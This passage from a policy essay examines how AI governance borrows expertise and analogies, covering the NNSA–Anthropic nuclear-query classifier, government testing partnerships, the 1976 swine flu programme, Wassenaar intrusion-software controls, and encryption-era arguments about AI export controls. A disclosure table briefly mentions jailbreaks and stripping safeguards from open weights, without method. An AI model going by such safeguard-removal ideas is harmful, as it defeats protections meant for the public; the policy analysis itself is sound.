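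The false-alarm rate matters because harmful conversations are rare in ordinary use. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations about nuclear subjects, 100 of which are harmful, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would catch about 95 harmful conversations and flag 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong, even though it would classify about 99% of all the conversations correctly.

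Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing events. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. These examples are encouraging, but the company did not publish error rates for real use. In August 2025 it was monitoring only a limited share of Claude's traffic this way, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

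#### Khlaaf's objection

Khlaaf called the project security theatre. According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data. On this view, if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it cannot reveal them, so the classifier has nothing to protect.

This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could recite a classified weapon design, but a less convincing reason to do without a classifier. A model might help someone without using any secret documents, by explaining published physics, correcting their calculations or combining facts from many sources. Judging whether Claude could do this well enough to matter requires the NNSA's red-teaming results, which the public cannot see, so very few people can measure the risk that Khlaaf and Anthropic disagree about.

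### Specialists on loan across the government

The US government has extended this kind of lending to other subjects. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) taskforce. Its first members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and from the NSA and NIH, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

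The Department of Energy said the TRAINS taskforce would cover subjects including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. No single office could easily hire experts in all of these, but the taskforce lets a biologist at NIH or a weapons scientist at a national laboratory help test a model without leaving their job.

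In May 2026 CAISI announced more agreements with AI developers. NIST (2026) said that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. This partly solves the problem of model refusals. NIST also said that specialists from across the government can take part in the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

#### The dispute with Anthropic

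Lending works only while lender and borrower are on good terms. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, Associated Press). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

The feud between Trump and Anthropic threatened the partnership that had produced the nuclear classifier, even though the feud wasn't about the classifier. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and every use of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Agencies had six months to phase out the technology.

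Anthropic could keep running a classifier it already had, but testing a new model in a top-secret environment would be harder, since an agency has to use the technology to test it. The break with the government was only partial, because CAISI tested the safeguards on Fable 5 in June. Still, a company that relies on one agency for knowledge it may not hold itself has no obvious substitute if that agency withdraws.

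A more modest approach is to teach specialists about each other's fields. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, took a first group of nuclear policy professionals to the San Francisco Bay Area for a week in 2026. Murphy's *Two Black Boxes* argues that people who build AI and people who make nuclear policy urgently need to understand each other's work. A week may help participants learn whom to call and what to ask about AI, though it will not make them experts.

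### Risks of borrowing experts

#### Assumptions from the old field

Nuclear specialists are used to a field where the most dangerous information is secret and few people legitimately need it. That experience helps them spot questions about weapons, but it is a worse guide to software flaws, because thousands of ordinary companies need to know about a flaw before they can repair it.

*Good governance as a response to discontents?* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) observes that AI ethics relies mainly on the principles of biomedical ethics, such as doing good, avoiding harm and respecting people's autonomy. Universities already had review boards that knew how to apply them. But biomedical ethics usually assumes that the research is worth doing and that the main task is to protect the patients who take part. The first assumption normally holds for a study of a new drug but may not hold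 for a new system for monitoring employees.

Ulnicane and colleagues add that this borrowing from medicine drew attention away from computer ethics, a closer field. Specialists in computer ethics had been writing about privacy, trust and the power of machines since the early days of digital computing, and had their own journals and conferences by the 1980s, but AI policy made little use of their work. The researchers belonged to a centre for computing and social responsibility, so they were defending their own subject, but it is still odd that people writing about computers turned first to medicine.

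#### Secrecy

The NNSA could help because it knew things that Anthropic did not, but this also means that outsiders cannot check all of its advice. An independent scientist without clearance would find it hard to notice if the agency's list of warning signs left out an important route to a weapon or covered too many innocent questions.

Closer ties can also put secrets at risk. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that sensitive data now moves among more organisations, some with weaker security than others. An attacker who breaks into an AI company might then reach information connected with nuclear weapons. CSIS thinks the higher stakes may deter some adversaries, but that an attack would be more likely to lead to a wider conflict.

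#### Moving between government and companies

People who have worked in both government and AI companies understand what each needs. A former NSA director can tell a company how a foreign intelligence service might try to steal its model weights, and a former company researcher can tell a government tester which results are easy to fake. But either could favour old colleagues or avoid offending a future employer.

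Removing Burns was one way to deal with a possible conflict of interest. It eliminated any chance that he would favour Anthropic, but CAISI also lost a director with recent experience inside a frontier company, which few officials have. The White House was in open conflict with Anthropic at the time, so its decision may have had more to do with that company than with a general rule about conflicts of interest.

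A general rule would apply equally to people from every developer. For example, new officials could stay out of decisions about a former employer for a fixed period, and departing officials could wait before joining a company they had tested. Such rules would also make staffing harder, especially in an office that needs most of its senior staff to work on the same few companies.

### Studies of lessons across technologies

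Researchers have also looked for lessons more systematically. Hatz, for example, reviewed the nuclear comparison by searching academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that drew on nuclear history or theory to advise on AI. Hatz excluded works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or that made no recommendations.

The second exclusion affects the result. A historian who studied the nuclear case and decided it held no lessons for AI policymakers might make no recommendation, so their work would not be among the 43. Hatz's finding that writers use the comparison in several valuable ways is less surprising given that every writer in the sample found some use for it.

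The works disagree about what the nuclear past teaches, even on a single subject such as secrecy. Grace judged that the physicist Leó Szilárd had limited or ambiguous success at best when he tried in the 1930s to persuade colleagues to keep quiet about research that might lead to a bomb. Toby Ord looked at the Manhattan Project, whose secrets reached the Soviet Union through spies. He concluded that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals close behind would leave them little time. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage an organisation's decisions and the trust that countries need to cooperate.

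All three could be right. Secrecy might slow a rival by a few months and still make officials' decisions worse. Policymakers cannot work out how much to keep secret from the number of studies that cite the Manhattan Project.

The review also includes more specific lessons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals would likewise reject an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead. Jeffrey Ding studied American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with Russia and China, and found that complex measures are harder to share than simple ones. They require more trust because each side may have to reveal sensitive details of its own systems.

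Hatz also noticed that the comparison has changed over time. Early works often examined the 1940s, when scientists were warning about a weapon that did not yet exist. Later ones looked more at treaties, inspection and the regulation of power stations. Hatz suggests AI develops so quickly that the most relevant comparison may change before researchers have finished studying the previous one.

#### What AI policy documents borrowed

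Ulnicane and colleagues analysed 49 AI policy documents that governments, international organisations, consultancies and other groups in Europe and the United States published between 2016 and 2018. They then compared the concerns in these documents with research on how to govern new technologies.

The documents disagreed about whether the past was relevant. A US government report described AI's risks as similar to those of most transformative technologies. A European Parliament report argued that AI would change society so much that people could not even use the internet or mobile phones as a starting point. Some documents cited the internet as proof that a basic technology can benefit everyone, without mentioning surveillance or people who lacked internet access.

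Nearly all the documents called for both ethical guidelines and suitable laws. They endorsed the guidelines enthusiastically but warned that regulation might discourage innovation or come too early, although nobody yet understood the technology well enough to write good guidelines either.

The researchers drew six lessons from the older fields:

- involve companies, civil society and government in decisions, and keep the balance between them fair
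- let the state do more than correct market failures, for example by reducing harm and settling disputes
- direct the technology towards social needs as well as economic growth
- support cooperation between countries
- use existing research on the ethics of computing
- apply "responsible innovation", in which developers try to anticipate a technology's effects, consult the public and change course if necessary.

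These are reasonable aims, but most are broad enough to suit almost any technology. According to the study, business interests, which are usually better organised and funded, can take over forums meant for everyone. The study does not test whether countries that followed the lessons got better results, and its sample ends in 2018, several years before governments began testing frontier models.

#### Scoring past oversight

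A group led by Jennifer Kuzma, Jordan Paradise and Susan Wolf came closer to measuring how well institutions had worked. Their project, funded by the US National Science Foundation and published from 2008 onward, cut 66 possible criteria for judging an oversight system to 28. Seven concerned how a system had developed, 15 its features, five its outcomes and one how it had changed.

The group used the criteria to compare American oversight of medicines, medical devices, workplace chemicals, gene therapy, and genetically engineered organisms in food. Experts scored the systems, and the researchers combined the scores with historical research to find out which features tended to go with good outcomes, such as public confidence.

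The project was meant to guide the oversight of nanobiotechnology, which combines nanotechnology with biology. In 2011 the group recommended a system that could move between voluntary and compulsory rules as evidence accumulated, with strong public involvement and one body to coordinate the agencies. Britain's voluntary reporting scheme for nanomaterials shows why being able to change the rules this way is useful. When companies did not take part, the government had no plan for moving quickly to compulsory reporting.

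Scoring made the comparison more consistent than separate histories would have been. The scores still depended on expert opinion, and experts who admire a system may rate both its features and its results highly. With only five systems, it is also hard to tell which feature explains the differences in results.

In 2025 Microsoft published case studies of testing in eight fields: aviation, cybersecurity, finance, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear power and medicines. The outside experts it asked to describe how each field evaluates risk reported that every system involved trade-offs between aims such as safety, efficiency and innovation. This is useful to people designing AI tests, though Microsoft would be subject to any resulting rules. Describing how regulators test aircraft also doesn't show whether similar tests would work on an AI model.

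### Citing a precedent, adopting it and doing better

People often conflate a policymaker citing a precedent, an institution adopting part of its design, and the institution performing better as a result. Each is possible without the next. An institution can also adopt a design without mentioning its source, as Congress did when it gave the 2020 AI act much of the structure and wording of the 2003 nanotechnology act.

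| Work | What the researchers examined | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hatz | 43 works that apply nuclear lessons to AI | Citing, and proposals to adopt |
| Ulnicane and colleagues | 49 AI policy documents and research on other technologies | Citing, and lessons that policymakers overlooked |
| Kuzma, Paradise, Wolf and colleagues | Five older American oversight systems | Experts' views of how the older systems performed |
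| Microsoft's case studies | Testing in eight other fields | How those fields carry out tests |
| NNSA and Anthropic's classifier tests | Labels on artificial prompts | Accuracy of a tool built with borrowed expertise |

None of the four studies measures whether an AI institution performed better because it had learned from an older one. The classifier tests come closest, because their result can be checked against a correct answer. But even a perfect score would not prove the NNSA's help was responsible, since Anthropic might have built an equally good classifier from public textbooks.

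The two organisations could test whether the agency's list helped by building a second classifier without it and giving both classifiers the same new prompts. NNSA specialists would decide which prompts were harmful before seeing either classifier's labels. If the first classifier caught more harmful prompts without raising more false alarms, the difference would be a fair estimate of what the borrowed knowledge had added. Such a comparison is much harder to run on a law or a government agency, because a country usually has only one version of each.

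## Precedents that misled

Officials cannot test two policies on the same country at the same time, so they often judge a policy by comparing the present with an earlier case. The historian Ernest May found that American policymakers tended to take the first comparison that came to mind, ignore differences between the cases and reject evidence against it. According to Farnam Street, this left them about a generation behind, because they were trying to avoid their predecessors' mistakes.

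The first case people think of is usually the most memorable one, often an unusual disaster. May and Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, graded comparisons by how tempting they were. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, they wrote, the comparison with the aggression of the 1930s was "irresistible" (quoted in *ALLURING_ANALOGS*, 2015).

People also tend to notice similarities before differences, since a similarity is what reminded them of the earlier case. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* discusses comparisons between the war in Ukraine and Hitler's threats against Czechoslovakia in 1938. Anyone who makes this comparison assumes, for example, that Nazi Germany's lack of nuclear weapons does not matter.

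A more serious error is to expect the same outcome when the conditions that produced it are absent. For example, the biologists who paused their research in 1974 shared a main funder and had little commercial pressure to break the pause, unlike the AI companies of 2023.

### Neustadt and May's method

Neustadt and May proposed a remedy in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. Donato (2024), in *A Framework for Foresight*, describes several of its steps:

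1. Write down which facts about the present situation are certain, which are unclear and which people are only presuming.
2. When someone suggests a comparison, list the likenesses and the differences. May wanted further discussion unless there were at least three of each.
3. Put odds on the outcomes people expect.
4. Ask what new evidence would change their minds.

A difference between two cases matters only if the conclusion depends on it, so a long list of differences does not by itself refute a comparison. For example, the availability of antibiotics in only the later of two flu outbreaks matters if bacterial infections caused many of the deaths in the earlier one.

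### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill with flu. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The CDC found that he and three others had swine flu. Investigators eventually counted 13 men sick with swine flu, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, according to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), a later account by two of the officials in charge, puts the number infected at more than 200.

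Experts believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide and 500,000 in the United States. The table applies Neustadt and May's second step to what specialists knew by March 1976.

| Likenesses to 1918 | Differences from 1918 |
|---|---|
| The virus was related to the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic | Antibiotics could treat the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many flu patients |
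| It spread from person to person | Searches in the United States and abroad had found no human spread outside Fort Dix |
| Few people under 50 were likely to have antibodies against it | Viruses of this type had been mild when they last circulated among people, in the 1920s |
| It appeared among young soldiers, who had died in large numbers in 1918 | The only man who died had gone on a hike while ill |

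When the CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody argued about these figures. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but he got no answer. Neustadt and May later named the fourth step of their method "Alexander's question".

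David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote a memorandum for his superiors, including President Ford. Under the heading "Facts", he linked the virus to the deaths of 450,000 Americans in 1918–19. He called for a "go or no go" decision on vaccinating 213 million people in three months. Manufacturers had two weeks to order the eggs in which they grow flu vaccine, but the decision to start injecting people could have waited.

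Congress provided $135 million for vaccination against a feared swine flu pandemic, which never came. More than 40 million people received the vaccine between 1 October and 16 December, when the government stopped because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Neustadt and Fineberg report that officials estimated the risk at about 1 in 105,000 vaccinated people, eleven times the rate in others. Among 40 million people, that would mean about 380 cases, roughly 350 of which would not have happened without the vaccine. History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons* reports that more than 30 people with the syndrome died.

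Preparing was reasonable even at the advisers' odds. Suppose a new pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, a tenth of the 1918 toll. A 2% chance of that amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, far more than the number later linked to the vaccine. This is a good argument for making the vaccine in March, but a weaker one for injecting people in October, after months with almost no new human cases.

The study's closing chapter, *Reflections*, suggests that Sencer could have had the vaccine made and held it until a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. His staff had considered stockpiling and rejected it for a serious reason. The vaccine took two weeks to protect people, and air travellers could spread flu across the country faster than that. Some state officials later said they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, which might have been too slow.

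The advisers never properly compared the two plans, and there was pressure not to. One official warned Sencer that if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, the public would believe the government had done nothing. Alexander had raised the problem at the meeting, so the advisers could have seen it at the time.

### Nanotechnology and genetically modified crops

British opposition to genetically modified crops in the 1990s worried people who promoted nanotechnology. Many expected the public to turn against their field too unless they handled it differently. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), Arie Rip, a Dutch philosopher of science, called this belief a folk theory, meaning an expectation that rests on some experience but that people have not necessarily checked.

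Rip thought that nanotechnologists worried more about public fear of their field than surveys justified, and he called this "nanophobia-phobia". *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, a summary of his paper, gives the example of Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey*, which many in the field worried would cause a major backlash if it were made into a film.

The comparison between GM crops and nanotechnology left out how people would encounter each one. GM crops went into food, which shoppers could refuse to buy, and reached Britain soon after the mad cow crisis had damaged trust in official assurances about food. Nanomaterials went into many unrelated products, such as sunscreens and coatings, so opponents had no single target. In addition, many Americans had accepted GM crops, so the British experience did not show how people generally react to new technology.

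The limits of GM crops as a precedent for nanotechnology were partly clear at the time. *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006), a blog post about Rip's paper, questioned whether GM crops were the best guide to nanotechnology. In *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues examined the British GM controversy and asked how far the comparison held. Foresight Institute's *NanoPhobia … Phobia* described a study in which a significant part of the public expected nanotechnology's benefits to outweigh its risks.

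The mistake seems to have done little harm. Physics Today's *The larger world of nano* reported that some laboratory directors feared research on social effects would cause a backlash by drawing attention to the risks. If they had kept such research out of their laboratories, they would have lost useful information. But fear of another GM controversy also helped social scientists and members of the public get a hearing.

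### Hacking tools treated as weapons

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control, and each member applies the list through its own laws. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, it emerged during the Arab Spring of 2011 that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 the group, which then had 41 members, extended its controls to "intrusion software". A participant in later talks wrote in The Hill that the new entries covered systems for commanding and delivering such software, along with the technology behind it.

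The members treated hacking tools much like conventional arms, which a company makes and a government buys, so officials can license the sale. This was a fair description of FinFisher, a spyware product sold to governments, but not of the work of people who defend computers.

A researcher who finds a flaw in foreign software may need to send its maker working attack code to prove the flaw is real. Companies dealing with a break-in also exchange samples of the attacker's tools, often within hours. A licensing system designed for arms sales could delay both. Published information was exempt, but researchers usually report an unrepaired flaw privately.

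Just Security warned early that the Wassenaar Arrangement's wording on intrusion software might cover information about software flaws, and even programs that update themselves. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, predicted extensive harm to security research and proposed different wording. BIS still published a draft US rule in May 2015. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States* describes the "deluge" of comments that followed, many from people who feared the rule would discourage legitimate research.

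The United States then helped renegotiate the international text, and in December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who worked on the changes, told CyberScoop that people doing this work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence.

The original wording led to four years of negotiation and legal uncertainty. It may also have left some software unrepaired for longer, but nobody can count the reports that researchers decided not to send. The warnings from 2014 came too late to influence the 2013 text, but the encryption dispute had already shown that export controls on code affect researchers as well as companies. The negotiators could have asked defenders to test the wording against their daily work.

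The comparison with weapons was partly right. Grooten (2017), in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, thought it made sense for the Arrangement to cover digital weapons because they play an important role in conflicts. The 2017 amendment kept the controls but exempted some activities that they should never have covered.

### Should AI researchers publish as software researchers do?

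A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes the details. Publication pressures the maker to act and helps others protect themselves. Attackers can read the details too, but they might have found the flaw anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, found that people debating the publication of AI research had borrowed ideas and conclusions from the practice of disclosing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that such disclosure often favours defenders, but argue that nobody can assume the same about AI research. The factors in their framework include whether an adequate defence is possible and whether outsiders would discover the same thing independently.

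The answer can differ a great deal from one AI finding to another:

| Finding | Possible defence | Does the software practice fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak of a hosted model | The developer changes its safeguards for all users at once | Usually well |
| AI-designed sequences that DNA screening software misses | The software's makers issue a patch, and each supplier has to install it | Fairly well |
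| A way to remove safeguards from published weights | Nobody can update the copies that people have already downloaded | Poorly |
| A better method for making convincing fake videos | Detection tools may help, but viewers themselves cannot be patched | Poorly |

Independent discovery can change these judgements. If attackers already know how to remove a model's safeguards, publishing the method gives them little and may help a developer decide whether to release the weights of its next model.

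It is hard to identify any harm that the borrowed practice had caused by 2020, when AI models were far less capable. But it overlooked how long some fixes take, a problem biologists had already faced with the H5N1 papers in 2011, since a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than most software patches. Shevlane and Dafoe recommended that AI researchers learn from many fields and then write a policy suited to their own.

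### Must controls on AI fail because those on encryption did?

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, several critics compared the move to the encryption dispute of the 1990s. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris joked about printing the researchers' request to the model on a T-shirt and labelling the shirt a munition, as protesters had done with encryption code. *The crypto wars are back*, a blog post by the software security company Corgea, described the two disputes as the same argument.

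The argument from encryption to AI has three premises:

1. Copying is free, so a government cannot contain the technology.
2. Foreigners can build the same thing themselves.
3. Defenders obey the controls and attackers do not, so the controls mainly hurt defenders.

People who accept all three premises conclude that controls on AI must fail. How well each premise holds depends on which part of AI a government tries to control.

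| Premise | Hosted models | Advanced chips | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is free | False unless someone obtains the weights | False | True after publication |
| Foreigners can build the same | Probably true after a delay | Difficult, at least for now | True for models some months behind the best |
| Controls mainly hurt defenders | Depends on who keeps access | Mostly false | True of limits on models that are already public |

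#### Free copying

Corgea itself says the comparison is weaker here because a hosted model is "a served product with a real chokepoint". Anthropic used that chokepoint when it switched off Fable 5.

Chips are hard to copy, so a smuggler who obtains one has only one. Smuggling can undermine chip controls, but it takes money and effort each time. Open-weight models are easy to copy once they are released, so a control has to take effect before the developer publishes the weights.

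#### Foreign alternatives

In June, Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight systems to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If so, restricting the American models could only delay access to such capabilities, though the delay would still have some value. American intelligence officials also sought delay in the 1990s and achieved some.

A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers have equally good models. The same delay would help less against a new pathogen, because vaccines and better hospital preparation take longer.

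Chatham House argued that chip export controls alone would largely fail to slow China's progress. This leaves open the possibility that they might work as part of a wider policy.

#### Harm to defenders

The critics' best premise is that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that the experts behind the open letter to Lutnick, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, held this view. Moussouris, who had read the Amazon research, added that the model had responded to ordinary defensive requests and that removing this ability would make it worse at repairing software.

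She also wrote that the controls did nothing to impede attackers, which is an overstatement. Attackers who relied on Fable 5 lost access to it along with everyone else, although other models were available. Corgea made a similar argument, that attackers would never have applied for an export licence. That was a strong objection to licensing encryption programs, which people could copy without permission, but the developer of a hosted model can refuse service to anyone.

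A developer can also keep serving defenders while shutting out others, as Anthropic did once approved organisations could use Mythos 5 again. Officials regulating encryption could not do this once a program was online. But someone has to choose the approved organisations, and they could easily leave out small companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software.

Moussouris compared the June order with the intrusion software controls because both interfered with defensive work. Her comparison is fair about the harm but less useful for judging how long it lasts. The 2013 wording of the controls applied to researchers in many countries and took four years to change, while the June order lasted eighteen days.

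#### What happens when the controls fail

All three premises leave out a difference in what the technologies do. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so its spread made banking and private communication safer even though it made spying harder. A model that can find software flaws helps whoever uses it, including a criminal. The good results of ending most encryption controls are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if controls on such a model ended.

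The encryption precedent is still a good reason not to try to recall weights that are already public, but a much weaker reason to oppose controls on chips or on access to hosted models. People who apply it to all three could persuade a government to give up a workable control. This hasn't clearly happened yet. The main difference is easy to see, since Corgea pointed it out while making the comparison.

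### How a poor analogy can help

Some researchers would encourage people to use more analogies. i2Insights' *Harnessing analogies for creativity and problem solving* draws on studies of hundreds of hours of work by science and engineering teams, and reports that creative teams produced ideas twice as fast when they used analogies. This does not show that the ideas were good or that the analogies caused them, since a lively discussion may produce more of both. Still, officials with only two options could benefit from an analogy that suggests a third.

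Donato gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy's advisers compared a proposed American air strike on Cuba with Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. The military situations were very different, but the comparison raised a moral objection that helped persuade Kennedy not to order an early strike. His advisers also discussed the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade, but dropped both when the comparisons proved less useful.

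A poor comparison can still give officials useful ideas about AI, provided that someone checks the differences before the government acts on it. Treating hacking tools like conventional weapons led to a bad rule in 2013, but its repair added exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Officials writing the next control on a hosted model could start with those exemptions.
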